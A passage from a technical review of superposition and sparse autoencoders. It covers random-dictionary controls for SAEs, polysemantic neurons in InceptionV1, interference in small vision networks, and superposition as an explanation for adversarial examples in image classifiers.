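Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could change only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent became active. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

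The results below are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active per token. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as a text's language or sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact in the model's output without affecting others.

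| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE whose directions stayed near their initial values also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match trained SAEs and that the usual scores can't be used to show that an SAE has found real features.

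But "match" is too strong a word. The paper's summary compares control scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing with 0.72 on both for fully trained SAEs, but the two control scores come from different SAEs, and no single control does that well on every measure. When the comparison used three seeds per SAE and included more layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The fixed directions also carried some information about the real activations, because they were drawn from a distribution with the same covariance.

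A minimum cosine of 0.8 also lets training turn a latent a long way toward a feature. A direction at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68. An SAE can therefore score well on these tests even if none of its directions closely matches a feature.

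For probing, the size of the dictionary alone may explain this, because among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues made a rougher comparison for images, using trained and untrained SAEs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text and processes the images with a vision transformer. They inspected the images that triggered rarely active latents. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 represented clearer concepts than the untrained ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

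### When the right answer is known

SAEs can also miss features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activation vectors from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave their SAEs one latent per feature and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs rather than for each input, recovered only three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

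When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. On an easier problem, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs with a well-chosen L1 penalty recovered nearly all of 512 features in 256 dimensions when about five were active at a time.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the difficulty to the loss. It gives a theoretical analysis of a simplified SAE with no constants and no penalty, whose encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. If the network's overlapping features form opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy models, the SAE can minimize its loss by using the network's feature directions, but the values it computes for those features may still be wrong.

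In one of their examples, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The activation vector is therefore (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now has a lower value than the weakest, and the third has a value of 0. The SAE still reconstructs the vector perfectly, because it only has to reproduce (0.5, 0.2). No decoder could identify the original values from this vector without extra information, because feature values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same vector.

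Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery is possible when the features are so sparse that hardly any input contains two of them, but there is no general guarantee without that condition. As Shi and colleagues point out, this result doesn't mean that every SAE fails, and recovery is possible under other models of the data. But a large dictionary and a failure to find more features than dimensions are both weak evidence about whether a network has that many features.

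### What interventions add

Describing when a latent is active does not show whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers change the latent's value, put the rebuilt vector back into the network and check how the output changes. In the causal editing test above, they take a sentence about Paris, replace selected latents with their values for Tokyo, and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

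This is a more demanding kind of evidence, but the test lets a training procedure choose which latents to copy. With a large enough dictionary, the procedure can probably find a combination that encodes the difference between France and Japan even if no single latent represents a country. That would help explain why directions near their random starting values did as well as trained ones. Shi and colleagues add that trained and control SAEs both scored around 0.5 at the other layer of Gemma and in a Llama model, so only one of the three settings is very informative.

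Limiting the number of edits makes the test harder to pass by luck. Makelov and colleagues used a task in which the language model GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name, and tested whether changing a few latents could have the same effect as substituting the activations from a different sentence. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with fixed random directions did markedly worse on this test than trained ones. This is the best reply to the random-dictionary results so far, though it comes from one task in one small model.

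Intervening on a latent can fail even when the latent has the right direction. In a toy setting with known features, Bal examined 22 features that an SAE had matched with a cosine above 0.9. For two of them, the matching latent was inactive whenever the feature was present, so switching it off could not have any effect. In a deliberately degraded SAE, up to 17 of the 22 had this problem.

Interventions don't test every part of the superposition hypothesis. An edit works just as well along one of two perpendicular features as along one of a thousand overlapping ones, so a successful edit doesn't show how many features there are.

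### Four tests

To show superposition in a trained network, researchers have to answer several questions, but studies often answer one and assume the answers to the rest. The first question below is about the observation that superposition was meant to explain. The definition of superposition depends on the second and third, and the fourth is about whether the network uses the features.

1. **Are single units polysemantic?** The InceptionV1 channel 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, passes. An entry of a transformer's residual stream that responds to several unrelated things fails, because it isn't a neuron. Even a pass may be due to rotation rather than superposition.

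2. **Can more features than dimensions be read back?** The word-compression network of Prieto and colleagues passes, because a decoder could recover more known words than the network had dimensions. A dictionary of 73,728 latents on a 2,304-dimensional layer fails, because the experimenters set that number. Counting combinations of features fails too. Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable one-layer networks with random weights already make "A and B" readable for every pair of input features, as Shi and colleagues explain.

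3. **Do the directions overlap?** The cycle-detecting graph networks of Pertl and colleagues pass, although they had too few features for superposition in the strict sense. Overlap among an SAE's own directions fails. Any dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions must contain some, whatever the network does.

4. **Do edits along the directions change the output as predicted?** Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a small network to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons and found that each input feature used its own set of five to seven neurons. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried, Shi and colleagues report. That passes. An edit that changes the output fails if random directions change it equally well, or if nobody said beforehand what the change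 should be.

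## InceptionV1: polysemantic neurons and the features behind them

Researchers at OpenAI started the Circuits project to see whether people could explain a whole image classifier one neuron at a time. They chose InceptionV1, which was trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. Its layers run from conv2d0, which takes the pixels as input, through conv2d1 and conv2d2 to nine "mixed" layers named mixed3a to mixed5b. Neuron 4e:55 is channel 55 of mixed4e.

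After thousands of hours spent on single neurons, Olah and colleagues concluded that the typical neuron does something people can understand.

### Clean neurons and mixed ones

The best-studied clean neurons are ten curve detectors in mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels near one orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations, with a few gaps. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Feature visualization adds things to an image only to raise the neuron's response, so the curves it produces are evidence that curves cause the response. ImageNet photographs that strongly activate a neuron (its dataset examples) contain curves at the expected orientation. Drawings of curves also activate the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. Rotating a photograph weakens one detector's response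 and strengthens the response of the detector for the next orientation.

The other three arguments concern the weights. A detector's incoming weights can be read as a procedure for finding curves, and later neurons that detect circles and spirals use its output as expected. Researchers also set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

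A member of the project sorted more than 800 images for one detector, 3b:379, without seeing how strongly the neuron responded to them. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for an estimated 55% of its average activation. Many of the other images that activated it contained faint curves that the sorter had missed. The neuron could still respond to a second feature, but only rarely or weakly.

By contrast, the optimized images for 4e:55 show parts of cats and parts of cars, and dataset examples can confirm that the neuron also responds to both in ordinary photographs. Neither method is enough alone, because an optimized image may show only one of a neuron's meanings and a photograph contains many things that could have caused the response. *Feature Visualization*, an earlier Distill article, recommends checking a varied set of optimized images together with dataset examples. It reports that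 neurons with several unrelated meanings start to appear in mixed4d.

A neuron can also respond to things that look different and still represent a single feature. Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to dog heads facing either way. Calling a neuron polysemantic therefore requires judging whether the things it responds to are related, which is easy for cats and cars but harder for two curves at different angles.

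### The car detector

In mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer, mixed4d, has no clean car detector. The car neuron's output goes instead to several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs.

Olah and colleagues take this as a sign that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", meaning that training favored the mixing. They argue that mixed4c had already separated car detection from dog detection, so the mixing can't be explained by the two being hard to separate. A single weight in mixed4d could have copied the car neuron unchanged, but training produced something more complicated.

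The proposed benefit is that InceptionV1 doesn't need a separate neuron for cars. It has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, so it has many dog neurons that would otherwise be inactive when the image shows a car. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them.

This is a good argument that the mixing was avoidable, but a weaker argument that mixed4d had too few dimensions for its features. Olah and colleagues don't count the layer's features or test how well a later layer recovers the car signal. Rotation could also spread a car feature over several neurons, although the ReLU in each layer makes this less likely. Ruling out rotation would require measuring the directions of the car and dog features in mixed4d.

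### Sparse autoencoders on five early layers

Four years later, Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to the network in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, an ICML workshop paper. It covers the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons in total. The Circuits project had already sorted most of these neurons into families, so the SAE latents could be compared with them.

| Layer | Part used | Latents per channel | L1 coefficient λ |
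|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Whole layer | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| conv2d1 | Whole layer | 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| conv2d2 | Whole layer | 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Gorton took activation vectors from 10 grid positions in each ImageNet image, which gave around 10 million different vectors. Each SAE was trained on 5 billion vectors in total, or about 500 passes through the data. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce small activations. To avoid using computation on these, Gorton chose positions with a probability proportional to the size of their activations. The latents therefore describe the busier parts of images better than the rest.

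To interpret a latent, Gorton used feature visualization and dataset examples, as the Circuits project had. The dataset examples came from ten equal intervals between zero and the latent's highest activation. Sampling the full range matters because a latent can appear to respond to a single feature in its top few images but respond to many different things at lower activations.

The latent conv2d1/f/196 (the "f" marks a latent and "n" a neuron) responds to gradual changes in brightness across the image. The Circuits project had been unable to categorize the neuron that contributes most to it, conv2d1/n/44. The SAE splits this neuron into latents for brightness gradients at several orientations, color contrasts and complex Gabor filters, which detect edges regardless of which side is darker. The neuron may therefore take part in several clear functions.

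A similar split in mixed3b is harder to interpret. One neuron detects boundaries between objects and responds more strongly when one side has fur. The SAE has one latent for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur, both at the same orientation. The network may represent these as two features, or the SAE may have split a single feature.

Gorton drew artificial curves that varied in orientation and radius and measured how strongly each latent responded. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that no curve neuron responds to. These new latents are the paper's best evidence, because the gaps in orientation coverage were known in advance and the test used controlled images.

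The neuron mixed3b/n/359 responds to curves at two very different orientations. Members of the Circuits project had suspected that neurons like this help fill the gaps between the ordinary curve detectors. Gorton's SAE divided it mainly into three latents, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve latents rose.

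The L1 penalty might cause this. As with the diagonal latent described earlier, using one latent for a combination incurs a smaller penalty than using two latents for its parts. Suppose each curve activates neuron 359 and one other neuron. Using one latent per curve then incurs a smaller penalty than using a shared latent for neuron 359 plus a second latent for the other neuron, so increasing the L1 coefficient favors the single-curve latents.

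However, if the network really did have a feature for "a curve at either orientation" and further features to distinguish the two, the penalty would be the same and would still favor merging them. Gorton's result shows that the layer contains enough information to tell the curves apart, but not whether the double curve is a feature in its own right.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents its findings as examples. They seemed representative of a more general trend, but Gorton doesn't try to show systematically that they are. The paper doesn't report what share of polysemantic neurons an SAE can split or what share of latents have a clear meaning. It also includes no reconstruction scores and no comparison with an untrained network.

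### Features spread across branches

From mixed3a onward, each layer has parallel branches that process windows of different sizes, and it joins their outputs into one vector. To save computation, Gorton had trained the SAEs for mixed3a and mixed3b on one branch each. Gorton reasoned that a network would compute a feature in the branch with the smallest window that could capture it, so all the neurons for that feature would be in that branch.

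Experiments run after the paper first appeared showed that this was often wrong. Gorton trained an SAE on all of mixed3b and measured how much of each latent's positive weight fell on neurons in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated latent had about 80% there, others had almost none, and many were spread over several branches. Curve detectors were unusually common among the latents concentrated in the 5×5 branch, which agrees with earlier work on the neurons. In preliminary experiments, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b, while most latents in mixed5b were more spread out.

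According to Gorton, the correction doesn't invalidate the original latents, but it means that SAEs trained on one branch miss features that depend on several. An SAE trained only on the 5×5 branch also cannot separate two features that look the same there and differ only in other branches, so a latent that appears to have one meaning might combine two.

Gorton calls the spread "cross-branch superposition", but the measurement shows only that neurons in several branches help represent one latent, which doesn't establish superposition in the strict sense.

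Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on all the branches of the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each SAE had 16 latents per channel, with 32 latents active at a time, and was trained on about a billion activation vectors. In mixed4b, the latents concentrated in the 5×5 branch mostly responded to animals in particular poses or positions, such as animals facing left. In mixed4d, the latents concentrated in the same branch responded to animal parts and particular species, while color latents relied heavily on the 1×1 branch.

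In mixed4d, latents for animal parts had between 40% and 60% of their norm (a measure of a vector's size) in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 528 channels. If the share is a ratio of ordinary vector lengths, a latent spread evenly over all the channels would have √(64/528), or about 35%, of its norm there, so the branch would be only modestly specialized for animal parts.

The layers Bozoukov studied include the ones where the Circuits project found its most striking examples. But the paper doesn't trace the car feature from mixed4c into mixed4d or look for the separate meanings of neuron 4e:55.

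### How many curve detectors are there?

InceptionV1 clearly has polysemantic units. Testing whether more features than dimensions can be read back is much harder. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 96 channels, and Gorton's SAE for it had eight times as many latents (768), but that number was chosen in advance, so it doesn't show how many features the branch represents. The new curve detectors aren't easy to count either.

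Orientation varies continuously, so a layer could represent every orientation of a curve as a point on a circle, using only two dimensions. An SAE could still produce dozens of latents, each for a short range of angles. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that adding latents, up to dozens of them, kept lowering the loss by covering the circle in shorter arcs.

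When the points also varied in their distance from the center, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped dividing the circle and extra latents soon brought little benefit. This may be closer to InceptionV1, whose curve detectors respond more strongly to clear curves than to faint ones. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is more typical of real networks. If SAEs do keep dividing continuous features, they could miss many others. In one simulation, a single common continuous feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them discovered only 3 million features.

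The gaps that Gorton filled are therefore good evidence that mixed3b represents curves at more orientations than its curve neurons suggest, but poor evidence that it represents more features than it has dimensions. The interpretability company Goodfire has built dictionaries that give each such feature a block of several dimensions.

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, offers a way to group latents that differ only by a rotation or reflection. A group crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that works as follows:

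1. Rotate an image to 16 orientations and make a mirror image of each, which gives 32 versions.
2. Record the mixed3b vector at the same point of the scene in every version.
3. Train a dictionary to predict all 32 vectors from the one for the original image.

Each latent then has 32 directions, one per version. Rearranging these directions gives the latent for a rotated or reflected copy of the same feature. Two latents that match after some rearrangement probably belong to the same family.

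Gorton measured the similarity between latents by their best match over all rearrangements. On a two-dimensional map based on this measure, the latents formed clusters that largely agreed with the families the Circuits project had identified by hand. The 32 directions also showed each latent's symmetry. The directions of a curve detector repeated only after a full turn, while those of a line detector repeated after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down.

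An ordinary SAE on mixed3b gave less distinct clusters, which Gorton treats as an advantage of the crosscoder. But the map for the ordinary SAE used plain cosine similarity, which doesn't allow for rotation, so two curve latents at different orientations would look dissimilar even if the SAE had found them perfectly. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the crosscoder and how much from the similarity measure.

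The families matter more for counting features than how sharp the clusters are. If forty latents are one curve feature at forty angles, counting them as forty features overstates how much the layer represents. None of these studies has a count that avoids this problem, so it is still an open question whether InceptionV1 has more features than dimensions.

### Inhibition as a sign of interference

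The dictionaries can't show whether the network's own features overlap. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, looked for interference differently. If features overlap, an active feature will partly excite unrelated later neurons. The network then needs negative weights to cancel the unwanted excitation.

For each image, they estimated how much every neuron in one layer contributes to a neuron in the next. They multiplied the earlier neuron's activation by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation would affect the later neuron. They added up the positive and negative contributions separately. An image is maximally tense when both totals are large, so that excitation and inhibition mostly cancel.

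Hamblin and colleagues used a toy model to confirm that interference can make an input both excite and inhibit unrelated outputs. They trained small ReLU networks to output the absolute values of six numbers, each of which was zero on 99% of inputs. An exact solution needs 12 hidden neurons, because the absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 12, each number affected only its own output. With 10, 8 or 6, each number also excited and inhibited the outputs for unrelated numbers, and these effects canceled well enough for the network to work.

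Tense images alone do not prove interference, because inhibition has other uses. The curve detectors in mixed3b, for example, receive negative input from detectors for the opposite orientation, which helps them distinguish one curve from another. A second toy model had to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was active, which requires inhibition even when every feature has its own neuron.

To separate the two causes in InceptionV1, Hamblin and colleagues relied on a difference in what they should affect. Inhibition that helps one neuron discriminate should involve images specific to that neuron. A feature that overlaps with many others should disturb many later neurons at once, so the same images should be tense for all of them. They sampled 20 neurons per layer, selected the images with the largest total contributions for each, and calculated

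U = number of different images selected ÷ total number of selections

U is 1 if every neuron has its own images and 1/20 if all the neurons share the same ones.

When Hamblin and colleagues chose the images that activated each neuron most strongly, U was close to 1 in every layer. When they chose the images with the largest contributions, U fell considerably in deeper layers. Some images were in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 neurons, and most of these showed one clear subject, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. They argue that superposition therefore explains this overlap better than the possibility that the images contain many features.

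The trend fits the prediction that superposition should increase with depth, since early features such as edges are common and later features are rarer. But perpendicular features could produce the same pattern if they were rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose a car activates two neurons equally, giving (1, 1), and a dog detector in the next layer reads them with weights (1, −1). The contributions are +1 and −1, so the image looks tense even though the two directions are perpendicular and don't interfere.

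The measure therefore depends on which neurons a feature uses, whereas overlap between features does not. Hamblin and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the analysis with directions found by clustering activations instead of single neurons. This changed the later features they were explaining, but they still summed contributions over single neurons in the earlier layer, so the objection remains. The study is suggestive evidence that features overlap, and it shows that features are spread more widely over neurons in deeper layers.

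### Whether the network uses the new features

In the Circuits project, Olah and colleagues held clean neurons to a high standard. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. The hand-built curve detectors came close to meeting that standard.

No comparable test exists for the features behind the polysemantic neurons. Gorton's paper on the missing curve detectors describes what activates the latents but doesn't change any of them. The obvious experiment is to remove one of the new curve latents from mixed3b and check whether later circle detectors respond less to circles, especially to the part of the outline at the orientation that latent detects. If they do, the network would be using a curve detector that has no neuron of its own.

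Bozoukov does intervene on the network while tracing a circuit through three layers. The circuit starts in mixed4b with latents for animals facing left and right. These feed a latent for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds latents for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. One method Bozoukov describes for finding such connections is to remove the activation vector most closely related to a latent, find the vector in the next layer that changes most, and look up the latent nearest to it. But removing a whole vector deletes every feature at that position, so any of them could have caused the change in the next layer.

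## Other convolutional networks: measured overlap and adversarial examples

Researchers have looked for polysemantic units in several newer convolutional networks, mostly by judging what the units respond to rather than by counting features. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network in which each block adds its output to its input. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. These images look very different but share a subject, so the neuron may have only one meaning, like InceptionV1's dog-head neurons.

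In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people could interpret units in nine vision models. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then guessed which of two new images activates it more. Neither a larger network nor more training data made units easier to interpret, and none of the newer models did better than InceptionV1. Larger networks have more neurons to represent features with, but the result is consistent with superposition if they also represent more features. A unit can also be hard to interpret because it has a single meaning that people don't recognize.

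Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched convolutional networks for directions that combine several neurons. These directions were more interpretable than single neurons, according to an automated score checked against human judgments. Features that are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with single neurons would give the same result, so it does not show that features overlap. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) rewrites a network's weights to split one channel into several, each with one meaning. The method relies on each meaning activating a different pattern of channels in the previous layer. This shows that the earlier layer keeps the meanings apart, as InceptionV1 does with cars and dogs, but not that the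 later layer has too few dimensions for its features.

### Suppressing interference in small networks

If a network depends on superposition, removing small activations should reduce its accuracy. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding SoLU to the building blocks of small image networks designed for phones and similar devices. SoLU multiplies each entry of a vector by its softmax share, a number between 0 and 1 that is largest for the largest entry. It turns (4, 1) into about (3.8, 0.05), which nearly removes the smaller value.

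They placed every block in the same overall network and trained it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Inverted blocks widen the vectors before applying any spatial convolution, whereas ConvNeXt and sandglass blocks apply at least one at the original width. The networks also differ in whether they normalize each channel across a batch of images (batch norm) or each vector separately (layer norm).

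| Block | Normalization | Accuracy lost with SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted (MobileNetV2 and V3) | Batch norm | Nearly 50% |
| Inverted | Layer norm | 17% |
| Sandglass (MobileNeXt) | Layer norm | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | Batch norm | 6% |
| ConvNeXt | Layer norm | 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that inverted blocks rely on interference and ConvNeXt blocks hardly do. The large differences between them show that design matters. But SoLU weakens wanted features that are active together as well as weakening interference. For example, it turns (4, 4) into (2, 2). An inverted block might lose accuracy for that reason, or because SoLU makes it harder to train.

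Their direct measurement of overlap is inconclusive. They took inner products between the normalized activation maps of different channels, with 0 for perpendicular maps and 1 for identical ones. In MobileNetV3, most maps were close to perpendicular without SoLU. Adding SoLU made them more similar, although it was supposed to reduce overlap. The measure also compares channels rather than feature directions, so two features that tended to appear in the same places, such as wheels and car windows, would score high even if each had its own channel.

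### Whole scenes in single channels

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, looks for superposition in pixels. The method turns each channel of a deep layer into an image:

1. Run a photograph through the network and keep the activations of one channel, setting the others to zero.
2. Send these activations backward through the network's derivatives, which shows the pixels that the channel's response depends on.
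3. Rescale the signal at several points along the way. Training adjusts only these scales and offsets, so that a weighted sum of the channel images reproduces the photograph.

Shu applied this to ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Base. Each channel image showed the whole scene, but the images differed in texture, color and emphasis. A single shared pattern accounted for 77.4% of the energy in the channel images for ConvNeXt-Base on bird photographs and 95.9% for ResNet-50 on pet photographs.

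Shu then combined the channel images using the classifier's weights for the predicted class. The channels with positive weights and those with negative weights each gave an image of both the animal and its background. When Shu added the two images, much of the background canceled and the animal stood out. Shu calls the shared content "shared-scene superposition" and the cancellation destructive interference.

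As with the tense images in InceptionV1, two perpendicular features can produce the same pattern. Let B be an image of the whole scene and D an image of the details that identify the animal. Suppose the images for two channels are B + D and B − D, and the classifier gives them weights of 1 and −1. The positive part is then B + D and the negative part is −B + D. Both contain the scene, but it cancels when they are added, leaving 2D. The scene lies along the direction (1, 1) and the details along (1, −1), so the features are only rotated relative to the channels.

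The training objective itself may encourage each channel to show the whole scene, since each training step samples only eight channels. Shu's controls with untrained and random rescaling don't address this possibility. They show that training is needed for the channel images to resemble the photograph.

Another of Shu's experiments suggests that the last layer of ConvNeXt-Base is not short of dimensions. Shu removed 90% of the layer's channels and trained a new linear classifier on the rest, and accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%. Shu interprets this as redundancy. The layer has more dimensions than this task needs, although it may use the others to represent features that the task ignores.

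The channels do differ in what they contribute. Shu ranked them by how strongly their images emphasized the tail of one Birman cat, then removed 70% of them and measured the average probability the network gave to "Birman" on other photographs of the breed. The average was 0.61 when Shu removed the highest-ranked channels first and 0.83 when Shu removed channels in random order. This is evidence that the network uses what the channel images show, but not that features overlap.

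Shu also tried the method on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Training the rescaling raised the correlation between the reconstruction and the photograph from 0.009 to 0.217, but adding the positive and negative parts didn't make the animal stand out as it had in the convolutional networks.

### How an attack can use overlapping directions

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested superposition as a cause, because their toy model became easier to attack as it represented more features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice, since there are other convincing explanations.

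Suppose a layer reads a "dog" feature by taking an inner product, and 100 other features have directions whose inner product with the dog direction is 0.1. On ordinary images at most three of these are active, each with a value of 1. The interference is then at most 0.3, and a bias of −0.3 followed by ReLU removes it. An attacker instead raises all 100 features by 0.05. The dog reading rises by

100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5

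which is 0.2 more than the bias can remove, so later layers receive a signal for a dog that isn't there. Raising the dog feature itself by 0.05 would change the reading by only 0.05.

How much the attacker gains depends on how the size of a change is limited. If each feature may change by at most 0.05, using all 101 features moves the reading by 0.55, eleven times as much as using the dog feature alone. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the attacker gains less. The 100 small changes to the other features have a combined length of 0.5, and changing only the dog feature by 0.5 would move the reading just as far. The best combination moves it only √2, or about 1.4, times as far as changing the dog feature alone. When feature directions have length one, this factor is 1/√Dᵢ before any ReLU, where Dᵢ is the dimensionality defined for the toy model. If 100 features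 share 20 dimensions evenly, the factor is √5, or about 2.2.

Real attackers change pixels and can't set features one by one, so they also need pixel changes that move many features in the right direction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) points out that errors can build up over layers, because the false activations in one layer become the input to the next.

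### Toy models and ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in both directions. They trained 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often the features were active. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used in the attacks, but they argue that this should make the sparse models look less vulnerable, so it can't explain the trend.

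They then used adversarial training, in which half the loss comes from attacked inputs. The resulting models represented fewer features per dimension at any given sparsity. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the ordinary model had twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Robust models were often harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

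To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis took ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths, and fitted SAEs to four stages of each. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign that those networks have less superposition, and say they can't think of another explanation.

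Robust networks may discard some of the detail in an image. Their activations would then vary along fewer directions and be easier to reconstruct, even if no features overlapped. Gorton and Lewis standardized the activations, which removes differences in scale but not in the number of directions. Their paper also gives stage widths of 256 to 2,048 channels, which don't match a standard ResNet18, whose last stage has 512.

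Attacked images activated more latents than clean ones. In the last stage, the average number of active latents rose from 126 to 351 for PGD, an attack that takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. For a weaker, single-step attack, it rose only to 128. The theory predicts the PGD result, but an SAE may also activate more latents for any input unlike those it was trained on.

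### Predicting the direction of an attack

A more specific prediction is possible when the feature directions are known. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the directions that a classifier's last layer assigns to its classes. To move an input from class *s* to class *t*, the activation vector should move along wₜ − wₛ. This changes the score of every other class *c* in proportion to

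w_c · (wₜ − wₛ)

Suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves class 3's score unchanged if class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, but lowers it sharply if class 3 has the direction (1, −1)/√2. Both cases use two dimensions, so the arrangement of the directions determines which classes an attack affects.

Stevinson and colleagues first trained small linear networks to add up the evidence for each class and choose the largest total. They could calculate the best attack exactly, and the attacks PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. When each class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without also changing the correct answer. When the classes shared two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 76% for four classes and 11% for eight.

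Results from the same networks may explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. When features occurred independently, networks with different random seeds arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighboring classes were active together in the data, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow linear layer into image classifiers, just before the class outputs. They measured how far each adversarial attack pushed the classes other than its source and target, and correlated these shifts with those predicted from the class directions. The results below are for CIFAR-10. Overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions.

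| Network | Correlation, 2 dimensions | Correlation, 10 dimensions | Overlap, 2 dimensions | Overlap, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.12 |

The measured overlaps follow almost entirely from the number of classes and the width of the inserted layer. Ten directions spaced evenly around a circle have an average overlap of 0.61, and ten directions spaced as far apart as possible in ten dimensions have an overlap of 0.11. Any network that spreads its classes evenly would produce the measured values, so the agreement between the three networks is not strong evidence that architecture is irrelevant, even though MLP-Mixer uses neither convolution over neighboring pixels nor attention.

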